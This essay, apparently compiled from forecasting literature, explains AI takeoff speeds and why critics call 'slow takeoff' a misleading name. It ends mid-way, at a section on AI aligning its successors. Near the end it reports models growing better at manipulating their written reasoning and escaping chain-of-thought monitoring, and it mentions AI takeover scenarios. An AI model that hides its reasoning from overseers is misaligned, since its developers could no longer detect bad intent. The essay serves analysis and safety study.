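# Does a slower growth phase before superintelligence make it safer, and is "slow takeoff" the right name for it?

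## What takeoff means and how its speed is measured

Some researchers hope that artificial intelligence will make the world economy grow very fast, but still manageably, for some years before AI far exceeds human ability. Offices, factories and laboratories would change faster than at any time in living memory, but governments and engineers could still see what was happening and respond. The alternative is that AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable than people while the economy is still much like today's. The question is whether people would be safer if the years of fast growth came first.

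Researchers use *takeoff* to mean the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds it or, in economic terms, from ordinary to explosive growth. The endpoint is *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, accelerating AI progress that occurs because AI does the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* quotes Good and gives a modern version of the idea, in which hundreds of millions of AI systems of roughly human ability might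 compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

Speed affects safety largely through *alignment*, the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or society intend. Nobody can yet test alignment methods on a superintelligence, but a longer period before one exists would give researchers more time to work with systems that resemble it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other urgent problems, including the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space, and warns that people would have to settle them far faster than their institutions normally work.

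### Timing, length and shape

People who say takeoff will be slow may mean that superintelligence is a long way off, that it will take a long time to arrive once AI matches people, or that weaker AI will have transformed the world before superintelligence arrives. These claims are about different quantities, so a forecaster can accept one and reject the others.

A *timeline* is the time from now until AI reaches a given milestone. *Takeoff length* is the calendar time between the start and end of takeoff, and it means little unless the forecaster defines both points. Whatever its length, takeoff is *gradual* if weaker AI already changes the world greatly, and *sudden* if it does not.

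AI could reach roughly human ability in January 2032 and superintelligence in January 2034 by two different paths. On the first, businesses use weaker AI throughout the years before 2032, and by then world output is growing at 15% a year. On the second, weaker AI proves too unreliable for most jobs, or regulators keep it out of them, and output grows at 3% a year until the end of 2033. Both paths have the same timeline and a takeoff that lasts two years, but the shape of takeoff is gradual on the first and sudden on the second.

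Forecasts also treat the timing and length of takeoff separately. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, modeled both in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025). Its starting milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. For timing, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a median date of mid-2032 for this milestone, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. For length, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

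The figures for takeoff length rest partly on judgment. The model produced 26% and 43%, and Lifland raised both, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague on the project, trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, has since made the group's timelines slightly shorter, but an earlier start does not by itself change how long takeoff lasts.

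A takeoff that starts early can also be gradual. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, observe that even a forecast as aggressive as *AI 2027* may be consistent with gradual takeoff. Some writers favour this combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so people should be willing to give up some of the time before. This argument depends on timing and length being different things, but it also links them by holding that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.

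### Bostrom's classes

Bostrom measured the speed of takeoff by the time it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed matters because it limits how people can respond. A legislature can act within decades, and perhaps within years, but nobody can pass a law or redesign a training method in a few hours.

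Behind the classes lies a simple model:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it rises, each doubling takes longer, and the intelligence explosion may stay small.

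Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because the achievement would attract money and talent, and later because the AI would supply most of the effort itself. He also thought recalcitrance was more likely to fall than rise, so he considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one. The AI Futures Project's simulations depend on a similar balance. In the fastest simulations, each doubling of capability usually takes less time than the last. In others, the acceleration dies out, and superintelligence comes only once more computing power is available.

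Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the boundaries differently, calling a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom would class both a three-month and a three-year takeoff as moderate, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow.

The choice of start and end points can matter as much as the choice of labels, because two forecasters could agree about every event along the way and still report very different takeoff lengths. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that takeoff would last 1.5 years at full speed, meaning that a developer divides its computing power as usual and no regulation intervenes. That period runs from the Automated Coder to *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all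 cognitive tasks. Lifland's probabilities extend to superintelligence, which the group places well beyond that point because the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Tom Davidson's earlier model of takeoff started much sooner, at AI that could automate 20% of tasks, and ended at AI that could automate 100%.

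### Christiano's test

In the February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead measured takeoff by its effect on the economy. He calls takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling must come before the first two-year doubling. Critics dislike the word "slow" because a path that passes this test may reach superintelligence sooner than one that fails it, as *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) argues.

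If output grows steadily with a doubling time of *T* years, its annual growth rate is 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Time for output to double | Annual growth | Output after four years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | 113 |
| 8 years | 9% | 141 |
| 4 years | 19% | 200 |
| 2 years | 41% | 400 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,600 |

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the debate, so today's economy is near the top row. If output doubled in four years instead, growth would be about six times as fast. That is "slow" only compared with the growth Christiano expects to follow it.

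The four-year doubling also gives a rough idea of a *moderate growth phase*, a period before superintelligence in which output grows far faster than today but not yet explosively. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, about ten times the usual pace of today's most advanced economies. World output in a given year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a recovery from a crash doesn't count. At 30% a year output doubles in about 2.6 years, so a steady four-year doubling is below the threshold and a one-year doubling is far above it.

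The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise any growing economy would pass the test, because a year in which output doubles always lies inside some four-year period in which output at least doubles. The eight-year clause rules out some paths that meet the four-year condition with only two years of fast growth. Suppose output grows at 3% a year for a long time, then by 30% in one year, 60% in the next and 100% in the year after that. Over the four years before the year of 100% growth (3%, 3%, 30% and 60%), output rises by about 120%, so this path meets the four-year condition. It fails the eight-year clause because output doubles over the two years of 30% and 60% growth, but rises by only 27% in the eight years before them.

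AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same rule to all of economic history. The group, which studies the future of AI, searched estimates of world output for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably also broke the rule between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginnings of agriculture, when it doubled in 6,000 years, apparently with no earlier doubling in as few as 24,000. The Industrial Revolution did not break the rule, because growth rose in small enough steps.

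A sudden AI takeoff would be a kind of event not seen in the economic record for five thousand years. This gives the gradual view some support, but not much. Estimates of output in the fourth millennium BC are reconstructed from very little evidence, which AI Impacts acknowledges particularly for the earliest period. The whole record also contains only a few large changes in growth to generalise from.

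### Where the two measures disagree

Much of what Christiano calls slow takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's classes, because a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense would take decades. If AI reached human level at the start of the four-year doubling, and superintelligence arrived at the end of the one-year doubling that follows, takeoff would last five years, well within the "months or years" of Bostrom's moderate class. Christiano expected it to take years, not months or decades, to get from AI strong enough for growth of around 50% a year to AI strong enough for 100%.

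Neither measure can be converted into the other, though, because Bostrom's classes begin at human-level AI and Christiano's test depends heavily on what happens before it. Weaker AI could double world output over four years, after which the first human-level system might improve itself to superintelligence within a week. Christiano would call that takeoff slow, but it would be close to fast by Bostrom's classes. Alternatively, a company could spend three years secretly turning human-level AI into superintelligence while the economy grows at 3%, and then release it. That takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's classes, but it would fail Christiano's test if output doubled in the year after release.

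Sarma and colleagues trace the divergence to this possibility of rapid progress inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson distinguishes *capabilities takeoff speed*, how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from *impact takeoff speed*, how quickly its effect on the world increases over the same period. Economic output measures impact, and some forecasters object to using output at all because AI could become dangerous before it shows up in growth figures.

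Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk and Christiano's main opponent on this question, expects AI's capability to grow with almost no corresponding growth in its impact. In an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky predicted economic growth of around 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, with no four-year doubling of output along the way. Yudkowsky did not deny that weaker systems would come first, but the two disagreed about how much those systems would change the world, because a precursor with 95% of the technology might have far less than 10% of the effect. Christiano thought that AI a little short of superintelligence would already have an enormous effect, but by Alexander's account still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

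## Why critics say "slow takeoff" is the wrong name

The 2018 essay that made "slow takeoff" popular also contains the main complaint against the name. Christiano headed one passage "Slower takeoff means faster progress", and Yudkowsky later went through it in an exchange with him. Christiano argued that the two sides disagree mainly about the years before superintelligence, and much less about what follows. In a "slow" takeoff, weaker AI is already remaking industries and laboratories during those years, which would look fairly ordinary in a "fast" one. AI therefore has large effects sooner if takeoff is "slow".

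Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, wants people to stop using the name. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Arnold recalls long understanding "slow takeoff" as a claim about timing, roughly what people now call long timelines. The mistake was easy to make because Christiano happened to expect both longer timelines and a smoother takeoff, so anyone who learned the term from Christiano's forecasts could have attached it to either belief.

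Arnold thinks the confusion has already wasted a lot of time on LessWrong, and worries more about policymakers, who may hear the term without its definition. A minister who hears that experts expect a slow takeoff could reasonably decide that AI legislation can wait for the next parliament. But those experts may mean that AI will double the world economy within a few years, and that the disruption will start earlier than it would on the "fast" path.

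Arnold names no policymaker who has made this mistake, but predicts the harm and offers to bet on it. There is better evidence that people in the field misread the term. Arnold misread it for years. One reader of an essay arguing for short timelines and "slow, continuous takeoff" kept taking that phrase to mean long timelines, even though the essay's title began with "short timelines". A reviewer of Arnold's post remembered slow takeoff as a reason for optimism, because people would have time to fix things as AI gradually became more powerful. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Christiano's definition, which allows a "slow" takeoff to end within about five years of starting.

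Davidson also considers the name a misnomer, because progress can be gradual and continuous but still fast. Davidson therefore estimates takeoff in years, and expects going from 20% automation to full automation to take about three, which few people outside the field would call slow.

### Does a gradual takeoff arrive sooner?

The title of Arnold's post makes a stronger claim than that the word "slow" is confusing. Arnold weakly expects a smooth takeoff to reach superintelligence earlier, on average, than a sharp one, because developers would use each generation of AI to help build the next. In a sharp takeoff, they would get little help from AI until near the end.

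*For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* sets out the argument more fully. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI of roughly human ability across most kinds of work.) If weaker systems are useful, they speed up AI research directly. They also make money, which attracts funding, talent and computing power, and they take over some people's jobs, which frees those people to work on AI. If weaker systems are nearly useless, human researchers have to develop AGI without this help.

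A toy model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose AGI requires 20 units of research, and human researchers without AI help complete one unit a year. If AI is no use until the last unit is done, AGI takes 20 years. Now suppose instead that AI helps in proportion to the research already completed. If *x* is the number of units done so far, research proceeds at a speed of

*dx/dt = 1 + x/10*

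units a year. Starting from *x* = 0, the solution is *x* = 10(e^(*t*/10) − 1). Research reaches 20 units when e^(*t*/10) = 3, so AGI arrives after 10 ln 3 years, or about 11.

| Units of research done | Year reached without AI help | Year reached with AI help | Research speed with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 15 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 11.0 | 3.0 |

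On a graph of research speed against time, the area under the curve is the amount of research done, which must total 20 on both paths. Without AI help, the curve is a flat line at a height of 1, so the research takes 20 years. With AI help, the average height is about 1.8, so it takes 11 years.

The model also shows why "slow" is misleading. Suppose takeoff starts when AI has doubled the speed of research and ends at AGI. On the gradual path, takeoff lasts about four years, from just before year 7 to year 11. On the sudden path, AI has no effect on research until year 20, when takeoff starts and ends at the same moment. The "slow" takeoff does last longer, but it ends nine years before the "fast" one begins.

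The size of the gap depends on how much AI speeds up research, and that number is invented. If AI adds only 20% to the speed of research by the end, instead of 200%, AGI takes about 18 years. The gap also depends on when the help comes. If AI is useless for the first 15 units of research and then triples the speed by the twentieth, AGI again takes almost 18 years, even though research ends up as fast as on the 11-year path. Any help at any stage still brings the total below 20 years.

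Opposition could cancel some of the gain. Governments would notice useful AI, and might restrict research if they saw it taking jobs or causing accidents. If regulators halved the speed of research from the tenth unit onwards, AGI would take about 15 years. To delay it past year 20, they would have to cut the speed by more than two-thirds and keep it there. In the toy model, governments have no reason to intervene on the sudden path, because nothing alarming happens before AGI.

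### What the comparison holds fixed

All these figures assume that both paths require the same 20 units, and readers of *For every choice of AGI difficulty* questioned that assumption. One reader objected to the essay's original title, "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", because one person can consistently expect a sudden takeoff next week while another expects a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. The phrase "all else being equal" didn't solve the problem, because two such different histories can't be equal in everything. A forecaster could hold fixed total research effort, only human research effort, or the rules for deciding what to fund, and each choice gives a different comparison. The author accepted the criticism and added the condition about difficulty to the title.

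Another reader thought that even this condition left too much unspecified, and reversed the result by fixing a different date. In this reader's example, AI that is halfway to AGI arrives in year 10 on both paths. On the sudden path the rest follows at once, so AGI also arrives in year 10. On the gradual path the remaining half takes five years, so AGI arrives in year 15. The reader then allowed for the help that weaker AI gives to research, which brought AGI on the gradual path up to the middle of year 12, still later than on the sudden path.

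This example doesn't refute the toy model, because it changes how much work remains. If everything after the halfway point requires no further research, the sudden path requires 10 units of research and the gradual path requires 20. The toy model then gives 10 years for the sudden path and 11 for the gradual one, so the order reverses in the model too. The two paths tie when the sudden one requires about 11 units. Anyone who believes an undiscovered insight would make the second half of the work unnecessary should therefore expect the sudden path to be quicker.

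It isn't obvious which comparison a forecaster should prefer. Forecasters can observe how capable AI is now and how quickly it has been improving, but not how much research AGI requires, so holding fixed the date of half-capable AI is closer to their situation. Holding fixed the difficulty of AGI is better for judging cause and effect, for example when a government wants to know whether wider use of AI will bring AGI forward.

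Investment could also reach a limit. If developers on the sudden path already have all the money and people they can usefully employ, extra funding on the gradual path won't bring AGI any sooner. But weaker AI might still speed up research by finding better algorithms or catching mistakes in experiments. The two paths would take equally long only if extra work from AI were as useless as extra money, perhaps because every experiment has to wait for the same scarce chips.

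The researcher Stefan Schubert offered an apparent counterexample. A sudden takeoff could produce AGI tomorrow, but a gradual one could not, since weaker AI would need time to change the world first. One reply was that Schubert had compared two different levels of difficulty. AGI could arrive tomorrow only if people already know almost everything they need to build it, and they don't if takeoff is going to be gradual. This reply defends the claim by narrowing it, because AGI that is one day's work away has no gradual path of equal difficulty to compare with.

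Another objection is that Christiano's test relies on a link between research and economic output that may weaken when progress is rapid. A laboratory that is improving its models quickly may not turn the current one into a product, because a better one will be ready in a few months. When progress is slow, the laboratory has good reason to sell what it has, and its customers have time to learn to use it. Rapid progress could therefore come in gradual steps inside the laboratory and still count as "fast" by Christiano's test.

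Without these complications, the claim is close to a truism. In one reader's restatement, faster growth before takeoff means shorter timelines for any given difficulty. Nobody disputes this. It's enough to show that "slow" is a poor word for the path with faster early growth, but it doesn't give a forecaster newly convinced of gradual takeoff a reason to expect superintelligence sooner.

### In defence of "slow"

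Yudkowsky called Christiano's wording "disingenuous". People who expect a gradual takeoff usually think AI's large effects are further from the present. They can call those effects earlier only by counting back from the date when superintelligence comes within reach, and that date depends on how hard they think intelligence is to build. In the graph Yudkowsky would draw, the "slow" line starts rising shortly before the "fast" line peaks, climbs more gradually, and peaks later.

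The toy model can reproduce this disagreement. Suppose people who expect a sudden takeoff think AGI requires only 8 units of research, and people who expect a gradual one think it requires 30.

| | AGI requires 8 units | AGI requires 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff | 8 years | 30 years |
| Gradual takeoff | 5.9 years | 13.9 years |

Within each column the gradual path is quicker, as Christiano and Arnold would expect. But the two groups are in different columns. Those who expect sudden takeoff forecast AGI in 8 years, and those who expect gradual takeoff forecast it in about 14. Yudkowsky's comparison of what the two groups believe is correct, and so is Christiano's comparison of two paths within one set of beliefs.

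There is also a reason to expect this division. People who think each improvement in AI is hard will tend to expect takeoff to be both gradual and distant. Someone who thinks AI needs only modest ability before it can improve itself rapidly will expect it to reach that level before businesses have found much use for it, so that takeoff is both sudden and soon. *For every choice of AGI difficulty* makes these points itself, so it disagrees with Yudkowsky less than the word "disingenuous" suggests.

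Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about how Christiano described the opposing view. Christiano wrote that on the "fast" path growth would leap from 3% a year to 3,000% without pausing at 30%. Yudkowsky expected no year of 3,000% growth, because everyone would be dead. He accepted Christiano's test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as output doubling within a year. But he thought growth rates were a poor way to convey what people who expect a fast takeoff fear.

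Other defenders of "slow" think that critics have confused speed with arrival time. Suppose one person sets out from Los Angeles on Monday to drive to New York, and another flies there on Friday. The driver may well arrive first, even though flying is faster. Likewise, a takeoff that starts early and climbs gently could finish before one that starts late and climbs steeply, and still be correctly called "slow". The reviewer of Arnold's post also took "fast" to refer to the slope of the curve, and so found the title's phrase "even faster takeoff" odd.

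Arnold's side can reply that people who discuss AI forecasts mostly want to know how soon something will happen. If a friend asks how soon someone can be in New York, it would be perverse to answer that the slowest flight gets in at two and the fastest at five. The person who raised the driving comparison agreed that "slow" misleads when the question is about dates, but thought that takeoff is more like carrying an ice cream cake to a party. The cake should spend as little time as possible out of the freezer, so a train that arrives at five can be better than a car that arrives at two if the train trip is shorter.

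The cake is a good comparison for the safety question. If a gradual takeoff helps, it's largely because people have more time while AI is changing quickly, and that depends on takeoff length. The defence works less well for Christiano's definition, which sets no minimum time between human-level AI and superintelligence. The defence also depends on where on the curve one measures the slope. In the toy model, the sudden path is far steeper around AGI. But at any date before year 11, research is moving faster on the gradual path, and by the end of that period it's moving three times as fast, so someone living through those years would hardly call that path slow.

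### Other names

Arnold prefers the pairs "smooth" and "sharp" or "soft" and "hard", which both describe the shape of the path. "Soft" and "hard" have a longer history, and Arnold suspects that listeners are less likely to mishear them as "short", the word people use for timelines. Arnold doesn't mention one drawback, which is that "soft" sounds safe, as in "soft landing". The two sides dispute whether a gradual takeoff is safer, so its name shouldn't imply that it is.

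*For every choice of AGI difficulty* recommends the terms "gradual" and "sudden", and recommends discussing takeoff "dynamics" instead of takeoff "speeds". "Gradual" and "sudden" also describe the shape of a takeoff, and people are unlikely to take "gradual" to mean that AI is decades away. The terms are imperfect because "sudden" suggests that a takeoff is short as well as that it comes without warning. A three-year takeoff inside one secretive company would be long but still seem sudden to the public.

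The terms "continuous" and "discontinuous" look more precise. Arnold would accept them but doubts that people will keep using such long words. A more serious problem is that almost any history of a technology is continuous if one looks closely enough. Yudkowsky points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. A takeoff that lasts a week could likewise be continuous from hour to hour. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the intermediate stages change the world, and a continuous curve doesn't settle that.

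Some readers of Arnold's post objected to every pair of opposites, because a single word can convey so little information. One of them observed that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. Forecasters also disagree about when takeoff begins. Some count from the point when AI has doubled the speed of AI research, and others from when AI has made it ten times faster. Another reader suggested naming the unit of time, as in "days-long", "months-long" or "years-long takeoff". Arnold agreed that numbers should replace the pairs where possible, but saw no harm in treating words like "smooth" as matters of degree.

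The reader who objected to pairs of opposites prefers to state a start, an end and the time between them. For this reader, one important interval starts when senior government officials realise that AGI is coming and ends when AI systems, acting together, could take over the world if they tried. Governments are most likely to take unprecedented measures in this period, so its length determines how much they can do. Both ends depend on people as well as machines, because an alert government makes the interval start earlier and institutions that can fight off a hostile AI make it end later.

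| Name | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow / fast | Length in ordinary English, shape in Christiano's usage | Many listeners hear a date |
| Smooth / sharp | Shape | "Sharp" can sound like "short" |
| Soft / hard | Shape | "Soft" implies safety |
| Gradual / sudden | Shape | "Sudden" also suggests a short takeoff |
| Continuous / discontinuous | Shape of the capability curve | A week-long takeoff can be continuous |
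| Years-long, months-long | Length | Meaningless without a start and an end |

None of these names describes the timeline, which is better given as a date than as an adjective. The reviewer of Arnold's post suggested combining "rapid" or "gradual" takeoff with "soon" or "late" onset, which at least keeps timing separate from the rest. For shape, "gradual" and "sudden" are the best of these pairs because they least suggest a date or a good outcome. Length is best given as the number of years between two stated milestones. Giving all three takes a sentence instead of the two words "slow takeoff", but it lets readers tell what would prove the forecast wrong.

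### What writers say in 2026

Arnold's request has had mixed success. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collected the terms that 28 publications used for AI-driven acceleration, from Good's 1965 paper onwards. Most terms had a single user. Later writers took up only a few, including "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "explosive growth" and "recursive self-improvement" (the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems), but not "slow takeoff". Cunningham's selection left out most of the forum debate, where the phrase was common, so this shows only that it never became standard in the more formal literature.

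Cunningham also quotes Christiano, who says a "fast" takeoff looks like a breakthrough within a small group, and a "slow" one looks like continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. This distinction concerns who drives the change and how widely it spreads, which is a separate question from how long it takes. "Slow takeoff" therefore had to describe how concentrated the change is as well as its shape.

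The terms that did spread are no more consistent. The economist William Nordhaus defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. The economist Robin Hanson used the word for a change after which the world economy would double at least monthly, and other economists use it to mean infinite output in finite time. Christiano's "slow" four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year, roughly one percentage point below Nordhaus's threshold. This is perhaps the best evidence that the name was a bad choice.

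"Slow" is still in use, but it has acquired another meaning. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI within a few years but think it will take much longer to transform the real world. Cotra describes this as a belief in a very slow takeoff, using "slow" in its ordinary sense of taking a long time. Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI would transform the world *before* it reached its full power, whereas the people Cotra describes expect the world to stay much the same long *after* AGI. Cotra considers "AGI" and "superintelligence" too slippery to mark the start and end of takeoff, and would rather measure it by AI's effects on the outside world, such as the pace of progress in physical technology.

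The term "fast takeoff" has lasted too. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the editor's introduction to Ramez Naam (2026) explains it to a general audience as what many AI researchers expect once AI becomes good at improving itself, and gives "FOOM" as another name. The introduction doesn't mention output doubling in one year or four. This meaning is closer to Bostrom's than to Christiano's, and it's probably what most newcomers would guess.

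Many specialists now give dates and milestones instead, so readers can disagree with a forecast without first having to work out what it means. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, uses the term "rapid takeoff" but ties it to a model's forecast of top-expert-dominating AI in February 2029. The date moves to June 2027 if AI gets better at judging which research results have real value as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes.

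The same month brought more argument about vocabulary. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of how forecasters had revised their timelines, discusses a post by the policy writer Dean Ball on the nomenclature of recursive self-improvement, and gives one section the title "Time Until What?". Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind:

- an AI system gains some particular capability
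- AI has some particular effect on the physical world
- human decisions can no longer change the outcome
- AI takes over AI research, leaving people out of the loop
- AI is visibly in charge
- everyone is dead

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to take over AI research in 2028, people to lose control of the outcome six months later, and no visible change in who is in charge until 2032. That forecaster could call the takeoff six months long or four years long, depending on which event marks its end. Mowshowitz also notes that recursive self-improvement won't begin at one identifiable minute, but finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and progress expected to keep accelerating.

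"Recursive self-improvement" has largely replaced "takeoff" as the phrase people argue about, and it is ambiguous in the same way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system can design its own successor without help, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI makes laboratories steadily more productive and the gains compound. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can build their successors entirely on their own. In February 2026, the newsletter *monday ai radar 12* declared that the intelligence explosion had already begun. Its reason was that AI was meaningfully speeding up its own development, which by Clark's distinction is evidence of the prosaic version.

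Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. People often support the idea of recursive self-improvement by citing how much code AI now writes. For example, Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. But if a company's staff decide what to build and then have an AI write most of it, the company is improving its products with a powerful tool. Whether the AI is improving *itself* depends on how many of those decisions it also makes. Like "slow takeoff", "self-improvement" could easily give a listener the wrong idea of what has already happened.

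Dan Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) separates three beliefs that people usually hold together: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each belief combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go, so a sceptic can accept the direction of all three and still reject the speed of any one. Someone who accepts the first two but rejects the third holds the view Cotra calls a very slow takeoff.

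Mathematical terms describe the shape of growth more exactly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes *singular* growth, which heads towards infinity at a finite date, from growth that is faster than exponential but never does so. For example, 1/(1 − *t*) is singular, because it reaches 10 when *t* is 0.9, 100 when *t* is 0.99, and has no finite value when *t* is 1. The function e^(*t*²) outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. Growth on the gradual path in the toy model is only exponential, with the speed of research rising by a steady 10.5% a year.

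The two kinds of growth differ mainly in their *generation time*, the time one generation of AI takes to help build a better one. Singular growth is possible only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, growth can be extremely fast but not singular. Engineers can measure generation time, so it is more useful to debate than whether takeoff will be "slow".

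Christiano started the association between gradual takeoff and long timelines, but his forecast has changed so much that the association no longer holds even for him. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless developers slow down. If such a system arrived on that schedule and then doubled world output within a year, takeoff would be "fast" by the test Christiano wrote in 2018, because output has not come close to doubling in any recent four-year period.

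## The case that a slower phase makes superintelligence safer

OpenAI made this case part of its public strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023). Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late, and by whether the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful successors is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. "Slow" here has its ordinary meaning and refers to the time after AGI, so this usage is closer to Bostrom's than to Christiano's.

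| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | Few developers to coordinate, then time to learn during takeoff | Little time before or during takeoff |
| AGI late | The most time of all, but harder to get, in Altman's view | Time to prepare, but little to learn from the real systems |

AGI that comes late and then takes off slowly looks safer than Altman's choice, which is AGI that comes soon and takes off slowly, since people would have just as much time during takeoff and more before it. Two writers who reconstructed OpenAI's reasoning on LessWrong conceded this. They had no contact with the company's leaders and weren't fully persuaded, but wanted to set out the strongest version of the argument. In their version, a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, partly because less unused computing power has piled up by then and developers find it easier to cooperate. In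 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, and most of them acknowledged the danger. Training also took so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it. A later takeoff might involve more companies in more countries, some of them less cautious.

That argument is about when takeoff should start. Four other arguments support the claim that a slower takeoff is safer whenever it starts, and each depends on its own assumption.

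### Experiments on nearly dangerous systems

Safety researchers who work far in advance have to guess what kind of AI they are trying to make safe, and a method that suits one design may be useless for the one developers eventually build. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this problem nearsightedness. During a slow takeoff, researchers would know much more about the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable.

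The recent history of alignment supports this case. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), observes that concrete progress on alignment has usually been tied to progress in AI generally. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI saw the value of this while developing its first reasoning models. Nobody could have tested the method ten years earlier, because no model wrote out its reasoning then.

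But the same example shows that a finding can stop being true as models change. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. A researcher who established in 2024 that monitoring worked would have needed to check again in 2026.

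Experiments on weaker systems therefore help only if enough of what researchers learn carries over to stronger ones. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, expects a "phase shift" once models surpass their human supervisors, and told Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in June 2026 that none of today's data comes from after that shift. Irving had seen a small version of this problem at DeepMind, where researchers trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. It did so fairly well, but its good behavior didn't carry over to poetry, and after they trained it on some poems, it wrote horrible racist ones.

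Irving's story is a reason to doubt any single result, but also a reason to want more time. The DeepMind team found the fault because they tried the model on something new and could tolerate its failure. When an experiment in making AI more capable goes wrong, developers get a weak model and can try again, but they might not get a second attempt after a serious enough alignment failure. Useful test systems are strong enough to show the problem but weak enough for people to survive it, and a slower takeoff gives developers more time with such systems. If a round of experiments takes four months, developers could run nine rounds in three years but couldn't finish one in a few weeks.

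### AI that helps to align its successors

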